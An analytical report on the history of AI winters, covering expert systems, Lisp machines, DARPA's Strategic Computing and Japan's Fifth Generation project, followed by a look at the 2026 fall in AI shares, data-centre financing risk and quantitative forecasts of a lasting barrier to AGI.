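By the late 1970s, researchers had turned Lighthill's observation about DENDRAL into a strategy. If programs worked best with detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, companies could sell programs that contained an expert's knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind DENDRAL, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional.

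An expert system has a set of rules and a separate program, the inference engine, that applies them. A rule might be "if the cabinet is full and the customer has ordered another disk drive, add a second cabinet". Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote the rules and tested them on sample cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that led to it and asked the experts what to change.

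The standard success story was XCON, the system that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure customers' computers. It began with 480 rules and shortened delivery times by months. DEC had 59 people maintaining its expert systems. Assuming each cost about $100,000 a year, the total was $5.9 million, or about 15% of the $40 million a year that DEC said it was saving. But at the same cost per person, five such employees would have wiped out the savings of a company whose expert system saved $500,000 a year.

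These costs came partly from a technical weakness. Expert systems could not learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever the products or the business changed. They were also brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. Senator adds that some systems solved problems that were not worth much to users. Doctors, for example, gained little from a program that diagnosed diseases, because diagnosis is a small part of their job.

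The companies that sold expert systems also made commercial mistakes. Many sold "shells", inference engines without any rules, although writing the rules was the most expensive part. According to Phillips, most customers' computer departments could not write rules without a lot of help, so the sellers became consultants, whose income can grow only as fast as they hire people. Many of the products were written in Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, which few corporate programmers knew. These products were hard to connect to customers' databases, and customers put very few of them into regular use.

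In 1986, forecasts for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenues at around $400 million, but warns that figures for the industry are unreliable.

Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, and startups with university ties sold both. Relational databases became standard in almost every large company, and Oracle, their best-known seller, is still one of the world's most successful businesses. Exaggerated promises therefore do not doom a technology that customers can use without hiring a team of specialists.

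A few companies later succeeded with similar techniques. A former member of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory founded i2 Technologies in 1988. The company sold software for planning factory production, concentrated on one industry, and connected its software to programs customers already used. Its revenues reached $362 million in 1998. Another company, Trilogy, sold what Phillips describes as a general version of XCON for sales departments, with much of the knowledge already built in. By then ordinary computers were also fast enough to run this kind of software cheaply.

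### The collapse of the Lisp machine market

Standard computers of the 1970s ran Lisp programs slowly and had too little memory for large ones. Researchers at MIT therefore designed a computer specially for Lisp, and in 1980 they founded two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell it. The machines had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools. By 1986 Lisp machines had annual sales of about $200 million, and Symbolics made more than half of those sales.

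Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Over about six years, the price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000, but comparable general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun still cost about half as much. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Venture capitalists had put more than $110 million into the two companies.

Phillips attributes this mainly to the economics of chips. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, a special machine that starts out four times faster loses its lead in three years unless its makers improve it just as quickly. Makers of ordinary chips could spread the cost of research over far more customers. By 1999, software on a general-purpose computer could imitate a Symbolics machine at about its original speed.

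Better AI software might have slowed this decline, but it would not have stopped customers from buying cheaper computers. The same cheap hardware that ruined the Lisp machine makers gave AI researchers more computing power for their money.

The companies also depended on the government. In the late 1980s DARPA cut much of the research spending that had made up a large part of the AI market. Tom Knight, who had helped design the Lisp machine and joined Symbolics, thought the company would probably have struggled even with better managers, since it faced competition from Sun and falling government purchases.

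### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s, was supposed to achieve AI by 1992, with computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government spent heavily on expert systems. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, including a self-driving vehicle.

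DARPA assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers were fast enough, but the methods themselves were inadequate. At the end of 1987 it abandoned its autonomous vehicle project, and its leaders moved computer research towards high-speed numerical calculation. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that the Reagan government's budget cuts also contributed, and that the programme's speech recognition work had gone well.

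Some of the abandoned work proved useful later. Research on self-driving vehicles that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became an important foundation for later systems. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a desert course of about 130 miles in a DARPA race. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after DARPA gave up on its vehicle.

The Fifth Generation project also fell short of its goals. Phillips summarises several explanations from books about the project, including unrealistic expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of laboratory in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. Computers that could converse fluently on almost any subject reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022, thirty years after the project's deadline. They relied on neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, while the project had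 relied mainly on logic.

Few historians doubt that a winter followed, but it did not affect every country. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### The comparison with the LLM boom

Senator sees similarities between expert systems and LLMs: both store knowledge that programs can apply to new questions, need specialised hardware, and quickly took over research. The main American AI conference had eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles in 1980. The number for LLMs rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025.

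The most important technical difference is that people had to write an expert system's rules by hand, whereas an LLM learns from existing text. This removes the bottleneck that made expert systems so expensive to build. But an LLM's knowledge may be wrong, and people cannot easily inspect or correct it because it is spread over billions of numbers. XCON's engineers, by contrast, could find and change the rule that had caused a mistake.

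Today's specialised chips also come from some of the richest companies in the world, so a repeat of the Lisp machine collapse is less likely. Haigh adds in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that governments funded most twentieth-century AI and it was rarely used outside laboratories, while investors fund today's AI and large technology companies use it widely. A single decision like DARPA's would therefore do less damage now, though investors can also change their minds.

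Senator describes another way a winter could start, in which companies race to deploy LLMs without understanding the risks and cause a disaster. Governments might then impose sweeping regulations, and funding for both products and research could disappear, even if the technology kept improving.

### How far technical limits were to blame

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether funders would still have withdrawn if the technology had worked.

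Machine translation would almost certainly have kept its funding if it had worked better, although a shortage of human translators might also have saved it. The technical limit mattered most for perceptrons, because their supporters had no way to train extra layers and so had no good answer to Minsky and Papert. Lighthill's criticisms were also largely justified. Better results would have made it harder to withdraw money from Edinburgh, but a research council that wanted to do so might have found another reason.

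Politics explains more of the American cuts in the 1970s. Congress was worried about military influence on universities in general, and its limits on military research funding also applied to research that was going well. AI laboratories could have kept more of their funding if they had produced something the armed forces needed, so their technical problems made the cuts worse.

The winter of the late 1980s had the most mixed causes. Brittle rules and a vehicle that could not drive itself were technical failures. But the Lisp machine companies would probably have failed even without these, and the later success of i2 suggests that better products could have saved part of the expert systems industry. Haigh argues that AI was vulnerable in its first decades because it depended on a few sponsors and on expensive computers, and had few products that could pay for themselves. This explanation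 still partly applied in the late 1980s.

Technical limits better explain why the promises failed than when the money stopped. Perceptrons were limited from the time Rosenblatt built one, and the combinatorial explosion is still a problem. Funders withdrew when a deadline had passed, a cheaper alternative was available or their own priorities had changed. None of the obstacles funders cited was a barrier in principle, and the money sometimes returned before researchers had overcome them.

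| Episode | Promise | Obstacle named at the time | Money lost | What later overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC report, 1966 | Automatic translation of scientific papers | Programs could not use meaning to choose words | Most of about $2 million a year | Learning from translated text, from about 1990; neural networks, 2016 |
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | Machines that learn to see and talk | One layer cannot compute "exclusive or" | Unclear | Extra layers trained by backpropagation, 1986 |
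| Lighthill report, 1973 | General machine intelligence | Combinatorial explosion | Unclear; about ten years of weak British support | Expert knowledge in narrow fields, 1970s; learned guidance, 2010s |
| US defence cuts, 1970s | Broad advances from open-ended research | Little clear military use | Unclear | New military programme, 1983 |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Software that replaces scarce experts | Brittle rules and costly upkeep | Revenues of about $400 million against forecasts of $2 billion or more | Ready-made products for one industry, 1990s; learning from data, 1990s onwards |
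| Lisp machines, 1987 | Fast computers for AI | Cheaper general-purpose computers | More than $110 million of venture capital | The same cheaper computers, by the 1990s |
| Strategic Computing, 1987 | A self-driving military vehicle | Vision and planning not good enough | Unclear | Desert race, 2005; driverless taxis, 2020 |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Computers that understand ordinary language | Goals too ambitious for the methods | Unclear | LLMs, from about 2022 |

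## Whether a loss of funding could bring a winter now

Companies are now borrowing to build data centres, so a loss of investor confidence could slow AI down even if the technology has met no obstacle. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in November 2026, though a fall in share prices alone is not an AI winter.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record in October. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the index lost 5.5% on 5 November and closed 11.9% below that record. It recovered a little the following week and then fell much further.

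Published figures for the week ending 20 November disagree. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, a Newsweek analysis, Croucher (2026) says the Nasdaq fell 10% that week, while the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg gives 5.3%. The closing prices settle the matter. The index stood at 25,136.27 on 13 November, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/13/2026* (2026), and at 22,617.73 a week later, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026):

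(25,136.27 − 22,617.73) / 25,136.27 ≈ 10.0%

The weekly fall was therefore 10%, and 5.3% was the fall on the Friday alone.

| Week ending | Nasdaq close | Change over the week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November | 24,579.43 | −3.4% |
| 13 November | 25,136.27 | +2.3% |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | −10.0% |
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | +6.7% |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | +0.2% |

The Nasdaq's fall in the first week was its fourth weekly fall in a row (*Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline*, 2026). The rebound in late November came in Wall Street's best week for more than a year (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/27/2026*, 2026). The small gain after that is net of a 2.4% fall on 4 December (RTTNews, *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street*, 2026). Stanciuc's figures imply that the index peaked at about 27,600 in October. On 20 November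 it was about 18% below that peak, and on 4 December it was about 12% below it but still about 4% higher than at the start of the year.

Companies that supply or run data centres did worse than the index. According to Fakti.bg, James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thinks that a "mini-bubble" in these companies has burst, but that nobody can yet tell whether the larger AI boom is deflating too.

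Analysts gave several causes. An AFP report in The Standard lists midterm election victories for measures restricting data centres, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a personal scandal, and doubts about whether profits would ever justify the spending. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Croucher adds that Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time that week, which tested how much investors would pay, and that the American government was paying almost 5% a year to borrow for ten years. High interest rates hurt AI companies because most of their expected profits are years away. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today at an interest rate of 3%, but about $61 at 5%.

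None of these causes is a technical obstacle, but the fall on 4 December had a cause closer to one. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) relays media reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, after a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. In September Axios had put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, so either at least one figure is wrong or they measure different things. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* also attributes the fall to a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late. The fall shows how quickly investors might react if AI progress stalled, though one disappointing model from one company doesn't amount to a stall.

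### Whether companies have cut their spending plans

Companies do not appear to have made large spending cuts by early December. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta said in their latest earnings reports that they would together spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. That is about three times what they spent two years earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure at up to $828 billion for five companies.

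Sources disagree about whether Microsoft cut its spending forecast. International Business Times, citing CNBC, says the company trimmed it from about $190 billion. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian report from 30 October, says Microsoft confirmed its plans. International Business Times estimates Microsoft's spending at $170 billion or more, so any cut was modest.

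These plans are a poor test of the market's effect, because the companies had announced them before the worst of the fall and had already spent most of the year's money. Plans for 2027 are a better test. Alphabet had told investors to expect another significant rise, and Oracle planned to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $55.7 billion. But in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the largest builders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*.

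### How a stall could become a winter

A large data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to order one before they know what customers will pay for. They are therefore spending on the assumption that AI will keep improving and that customers will buy much more of it. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". According to Croucher, the review cites forecasts that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030.

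Until recently these companies could pay for such projects out of their profits. The ECB found that in 2026 most hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, began spending more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in as cash. PYMNTS calculates that capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle in their latest quarter totalled $230 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its own spending.

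Debt fills part of the gap. According to Realtid's Swedish report *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the ECB review says hyperscalers have issued more than $200 billion of bonds in the American market this year. The review also estimates that technology giants had more than $4 trillion of commitments off their balance sheets by the end of June.

The ECB also points out that many of these debts will outlast the chips they pay for. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% interest, to repay in equal instalments over ten years, and buys chips that are worth running for five. It pays about $1.36 billion a year. When the chips need replacing, it still owes $5.7 billion and must also pay for new ones.

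Circular deals add to the risk. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The deal can still make sense if outside customers later pay the developer enough. But the ECB warns that until they do, it is hard to tell how much demand there is. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans, and now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support.

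Difficulties at OpenAI could spread to its suppliers. OpenAI has reserved about $750 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German investors' report. That is 15 years of OpenAI's revenue at the present rate. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres under a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September.

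A stall could turn into a winter through these links:

1. AI systems stop improving, and customers buy less than expected.
2. Investors stop buying new shares, and lenders charge more or refuse to lend.
3. Companies cancel or postpone data centres.
4. Chipmakers sell less and have less to invest in AI developers.
5. Developers can afford less computation for research, so progress slows further and investors become still more doubtful.

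The loss of funding can also come first. Higher interest rates or a scandal could frighten investors while the technology is still improving, and the shortage of money would then stall progress.

The largest companies could withstand a good deal of this. An extra percentage point of interest on $200 billion of bonds would cost the hyperscalers $2 billion a year, and the five in PYMNTS's calculation generate almost $200 billion from their operations in a single quarter. CoreWeave and OpenAI are much more exposed, because they depend on outside funding to keep growing.

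Even a severe funding cut would not immediately reduce the world's computing power, because the chips already running would remain in use. If spending on chips halved while performance per dollar kept growing at Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year, that year's purchases would still add about 75% as much computing power as the previous year's (0.5 × 1.49 ≈ 0.75). But developers could no longer sustain the fivefold yearly growth in training computation, and progress would slow if it depends on that growth.

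### Two readings of the fall

Gary Marcus presents the fall as evidence that the technology is failing to earn a return. He published *The great Generative AI unraveling* on 13 November, a week before the worst of the selling. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, published on 30 November, that spending is excessive but AI is becoming more capable.

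Marcus has predicted for years that AI would disappoint, so a collapse would help his reputation. Cahn's firm invests in AI startups and would benefit if investors stayed confident in AI, though he has questioned since 2023 whether AI revenue can justify the cost of the chips.

OpenAI's flat revenue supports Marcus's view. But Luke Lango, an analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, thinks customers are probably moving elsewhere, because Anthropic's revenue is still growing healthily. Cloud computing sales are also rising quickly. Amazon's cloud business grew 37% in its latest quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, and InternetUA reports that Microsoft's grew 48%.

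Cloud sales are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the buyers are AI developers spending their investors' money. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and received $10 billion from it in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Spending by ordinary businesses would be better evidence. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, while none planned a cut. But they answered between May and July, before the fall, and many expected to wait years for a payoff.

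Cahn has the better evidence on capability, since Epoch AI's index was still rising steadily in November. But investors may still not get their money back, and rapid progress could ruin some of the companies that paid for it. The ECB warns that cheaper models could undercut today's leaders. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as much, the sellers' revenue halves even though customers are getting more work out of AI.

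Croucher attributes the fall to concern about how companies finance AI, and thinks the fall could force them to choose their projects more carefully. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, also welcomes the scepticism and advises companies to find problems worth solving before they buy more AI. He runs a firm that helps companies adopt AI, so he has an interest in encouraging them to persist with it.

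### Comparison with the late 1980s

AI has far more revenue now than before the last winter, and most of its money comes from different places.

| | Late 1980s | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI products | About $400 million a year for the industry | About $50 billion a year for OpenAI alone |
| Sales of specialised hardware | About $200 million a year for Lisp machines | $115.8 billion in a quarter for Nvidia |
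| Main sources of money | Governments, venture capital and some large companies | Technology companies' profits, bonds and share sales |
| Use by businesses | Few expert systems in regular use | Most large companies surveyed plan to spend more |

Prices have risen roughly two and a half times since 1990. Adjusted for that, OpenAI's revenue is about 50 times that of the whole AI industry in 1990. Some customers would keep paying after a crash. Funding could also fall a long way and still be above its level of a few years ago. If the four largest spenders halved their $720 billion in spending, they would still spend about 50% more than in 2024.

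No single funder could now do the damage that DARPA did in 1987, but AI companies depend on one another and on the same investors, so they could all cut back at once. Growth is also slowing in some of the businesses that pay for AI. InternetUA reports that Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, and that Amazon's advertising business grew more slowly than at any time since the company began reporting it separately in 2022.

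Raising money from the public may also become harder. ECB staff expect companies to raise about $212 billion from initial public offerings in the United States this year, up from $44 billion in 2025, according to Realtid. Waves of offerings have often come at market peaks. Anthropic raised $91 billion in its offering, according to AFP, and has acknowledged that it may still need to borrow.

A sharp cut in funding would therefore probably hurt the training of ever larger models more than the sale of existing ones. That could stall the leading developers without causing a winter like the one in the late 1980s, when both products and research lost their backers.

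### What would survive a crash

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for an expected flood of internet traffic. Too many of them built networks at once, prices collapsed, and many of the companies went bankrupt. Croucher, drawing on work by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, notes that demand eventually caught up and the networks were put to use.

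AI data centres would hold their value less well than fibre. Fibre can last for decades, and engineers can make an existing cable carry more data by changing the equipment at its ends. AI chips become outdated quickly. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, new chips in five years will do about seven times as much work for the same money as today's (1.49^5 ≈ 7.3). Someone who bought old chips cheaply after a crash could run them profitably for a while, but not for twenty years. The buildings and power connections would last much longer than the chips.

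Trained models would survive too. Running a model costs far less than creating it, so another company could buy a bankrupt developer's model and sell access to it at a profit, even if the original investors had lost everything. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone who has downloaded one of these open-weight models could keep using it. The methods and the people who know them would also remain, as they did after 1987.

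A crash of this kind would hurt shareholders but could leave AI more widely used than before. Croucher warns that the damage would be much deeper if companies began to default on their debts. The ECB considers European banks well placed to absorb losses but is more worried about investment funds and other non-bank lenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil*. If those lenders withdrew, even developers with paying customers could struggle to borrow.

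### Public opposition and safety pauses

Voters could slow AI by blocking data centres. Croucher traces much of the opposition to electricity bills, and cites research published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research that found data centres raise electricity prices more for households than for businesses. AI shares fell steeply on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres.

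A company can respond to a ban in one place by building somewhere else, so local measures mostly cause delay. Delay is still expensive, because performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and chips that wait a year for a building lose about a third of their value (1 − 1/1.49 ≈ 0.33). Widespread bans would limit supply as a power shortage would, though a new law could lift them. The bans might also keep some companies from building more than they can sell.

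Developers could slow AI by pausing the training or release of models until they trust their safeguards. Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater. A pause of a few weeks would have little effect on funding, because customers could keep using existing models. A year-long pause would be much harder to afford. The company in the loan example owes $1.36 billion a year whether or not its chips are training models, and rivals that had not paused could take its customers. Its lenders might then stop lending to it, as they would if its technology had stopped improving.

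## How forecasters allow for an obstacle nobody has found

Nobody can examine an obstacle that has yet to be found, but a forecaster can leave room for one. Let b be the probability that some lasting barrier will keep AI from ever reaching AGI. Then:

P(AGI by a given year) = (1 − b) × P(AGI by that year if no such barrier exists)

Someone who sees a 20% chance (b) that an undiscovered obstacle permanently prevents AGI, and would otherwise give AGI a 60% chance by 2050, should forecast 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Their forecast cannot exceed 80% for any year, however distant.

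The barrier in this formula has to be permanent, either because it exists in principle or because nobody ever overcomes a problem of cost or method. A chip shortage that delays AGI by ten years lowers the second factor but does not change b. The probability of an AI winter is also different from b, since funders may withdraw without a barrier or stay in spite of one.

### How progress changes the estimate

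Suppose that ten steps of increasing ability lead to AGI, and that a barrier, if there is one, is equally likely to block any of them. If b starts at 20%, each step accounts for two percentage points. Once AI has passed seven steps, only six points remain for a barrier, against 80 for no barrier:

b = 6 / (6 + 80) ≈ 7%

Now suppose that a barrier could block only the tenth step. AI would then pass the first seven whether or not the barrier existed, so passing them changes nothing:

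b = 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%

| Steps passed | b if the barrier could be at any step | b if it could be only at the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 20% |
| 7 | 7% | 20% |
| 9 | 2% | 20% |

A forecaster who thinks the two cases are equally likely would end up at 14% after seven steps. The number ten is arbitrary, and nobody knows how many such steps AI has passed.

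Dreyfus and Chollet pointed to abilities that computers later acquired, and each time that happens, anyone who thought the barrier might lie there should lower b. Landgrebe and Smith are closer to the last-step case. They expect narrow AI to improve enormously without ever becoming AGI, so another solved benchmark is little evidence against them. Van Rooij and colleagues, who expect convincing "decoys", are in a similar position. Lucas did not put a barrier at any step, because he accepted that a machine could reproduce any particular intelligent behaviour. Marcus and Sutton name abilities that AI still lacks, but they think other methods could supply them, so their objections mostly affect the forecast date.

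Forecasters can also move the barrier to the last step before human-level AI each time AI gets past an earlier one. Progress then never counts against their belief, so it matters what they predicted beforehand. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone could expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow gains on benchmarks. But the forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 also tended to predict lower benchmark scores, so many of them probably expected trouble well before the last step.

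### What an 80% chance of AGI leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

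The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. If the panel does come to agree that AGI exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance of this by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 80% chance that the panel agrees by the 50% chance for 2050 gives roughly 40% by that year, although the two medians may come from different people.

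The missing 20% is not an estimate of b, because it includes the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100 and that a war or a ban prevents it. A system that met the standard in every occupation except one would not count, and neither would one that cost six times as much as a person. The panel might also fail to agree about a system that did qualify.

For someone who answered 80%, the remaining 20% is closer to an upper limit on b. If that person set aside 5% each for a late arrival, for war or a ban, and for disagreement about the definition, only 5% would be left for a lasting barrier. This limit applies only to barriers that block the abilities in the definition. Penrose, for example, could accept that a machine had met the definition and still deny that it understood anything.

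A median can also hide a minority who are sure that AGI is impossible. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

Earlier questions to the panel were even less suited to measuring belief in a barrier. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to treating the answers as probabilities, because someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has almost no chance. *A major flaw* (2025) adds that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, so a panellist who expected a stall had no suitable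 option.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive seem to have changed more than forecasts of whether it will. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In 2026 the superforecasters' answers implied about 40% by 2047 and 80% by 2100. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but the figure for around 2050 roughly doubled, while the figure for 2100 rose by only about five percentage points.

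### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which they asked people when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that science continued without major disruption. Respondents could also answer "never", which gave them a direct way to express belief in a barrier.

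Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 28 answered "never" for the 90% level. So about one in six saw at least a 10% chance that such a machine would never exist, even with wars and other disasters set aside. Seven answered "never" for the 50% level. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they averaged the dates.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran a much larger survey in October 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says the questions were almost identical to those in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, again assuming that science continued undisrupted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the combined forecast as a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by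 2047.

This forecast cannot show how many researchers expect a barrier. The survey team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's dates and probabilities, then averaged the resulting curves. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve whose total probability eventually reaches 100%, so the method sets b to zero for everyone, including a researcher whose answers levelled off at 30%.

The wording of the question also affected the forecast more than any plausible value of b would. The team asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though such machines could presumably do every job.

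### Forecasts of a stall or a winter

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, told the Guardian around the end of 2025 that there was a "clear possibility that we will hit a wall" because of "some difficulty that we don't foresee right now". Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* also quotes him as calling a stall "an unlikely scenario", though he gave no probability. The obstacle he described need not be permanent. He thought that failing to find a solution quickly could be enough to cause a financial crash, because investors expect advances to continue at the present pace.

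The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has treated a stall in AI progress as a possibility to plan for. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible but do not estimate how likely each is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment chaired by Bengio, also treats a plateau by 2030 as plausible, and the OECD says its own work contributed to that report. Neither document forecasts a lasting barrier. The stall scenario runs only to 2030, so a data shortage that ended in 2032 would be enough for it to come true.

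None of the five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a stall. In the slowest, "Slow Burn", AI progress slows but does not stop.

Forecasting websites have asked about a winter or a stall, but with definitions that differ widely:

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, 195 people had given a combined 29.5% to "AI-Fizzle" by January 2025, in answer to *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* In that world AI runs out of steam fairly soon but still has a significant impact. This is a stall, whether or not funding collapses.
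- A play-money market, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, stood at 24% in September 2025 and runs until 2031. For a "yes", people must act to halt AI, and its capabilities must appear to stop increasing for at least 12 months. An unintended technical barrier would not count.
- *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a forum post from 2023, gave a 5% chance that annual global investment in AI would fall by at least half by 2030. The post named limits to scaling, poor performance on unfamiliar cases and a shortage of data among the likelier causes.

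The last definition is closest to an AI winter, though it covers only funding. None of the three figures is the probability of a winter caused by a fundamental obstacle. Calculating that would require estimating both how likely such an obstacle is and how funders would respond to it.

### The share Cotra left for none of her anchors

In 2020 the charity Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. She used facts about biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then worked out when someone could afford it. She called these comparisons anchors and gave each a weight:

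| What the training computation would resemble | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a person's brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Training a network of roughly brain size on tasks with quick feedback | 20% |
| The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
| Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| What all animals' nervous systems computed during evolution | 10% |
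| None of these | 10% |

The anchors range widely. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts the first at about 10^28 FLOP, and her estimate for evolution was about 10^41 FLOP.

The remaining 10% is b in the formula, so her forecast cannot exceed 90% however cheap computing becomes. This 10% covers everything from training that needs more computation than evolution did to a barrier in principle, and her model has no way to separate the two.

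The evolutionary anchor may also be too small. According to a comment on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, it includes only the computation in animals' nervous systems, but repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which might take more computation. The anchor would then not be a safe upper limit on the computation needed for training.

Cotra's original forecast centred on about 2050. She moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says the original date is no longer plausible, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Correcting that error changes the expected date but gives no new estimate of the 10%.

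### Davidson's estimate from research effort

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, asked what a person should believe who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, begins by treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He puts the chance for the first year at 1 in 300. After n years of failure, the estimate for the next year falls to:

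1 / (300 + n)

By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 364. The chance of success within the next 16 years was:

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

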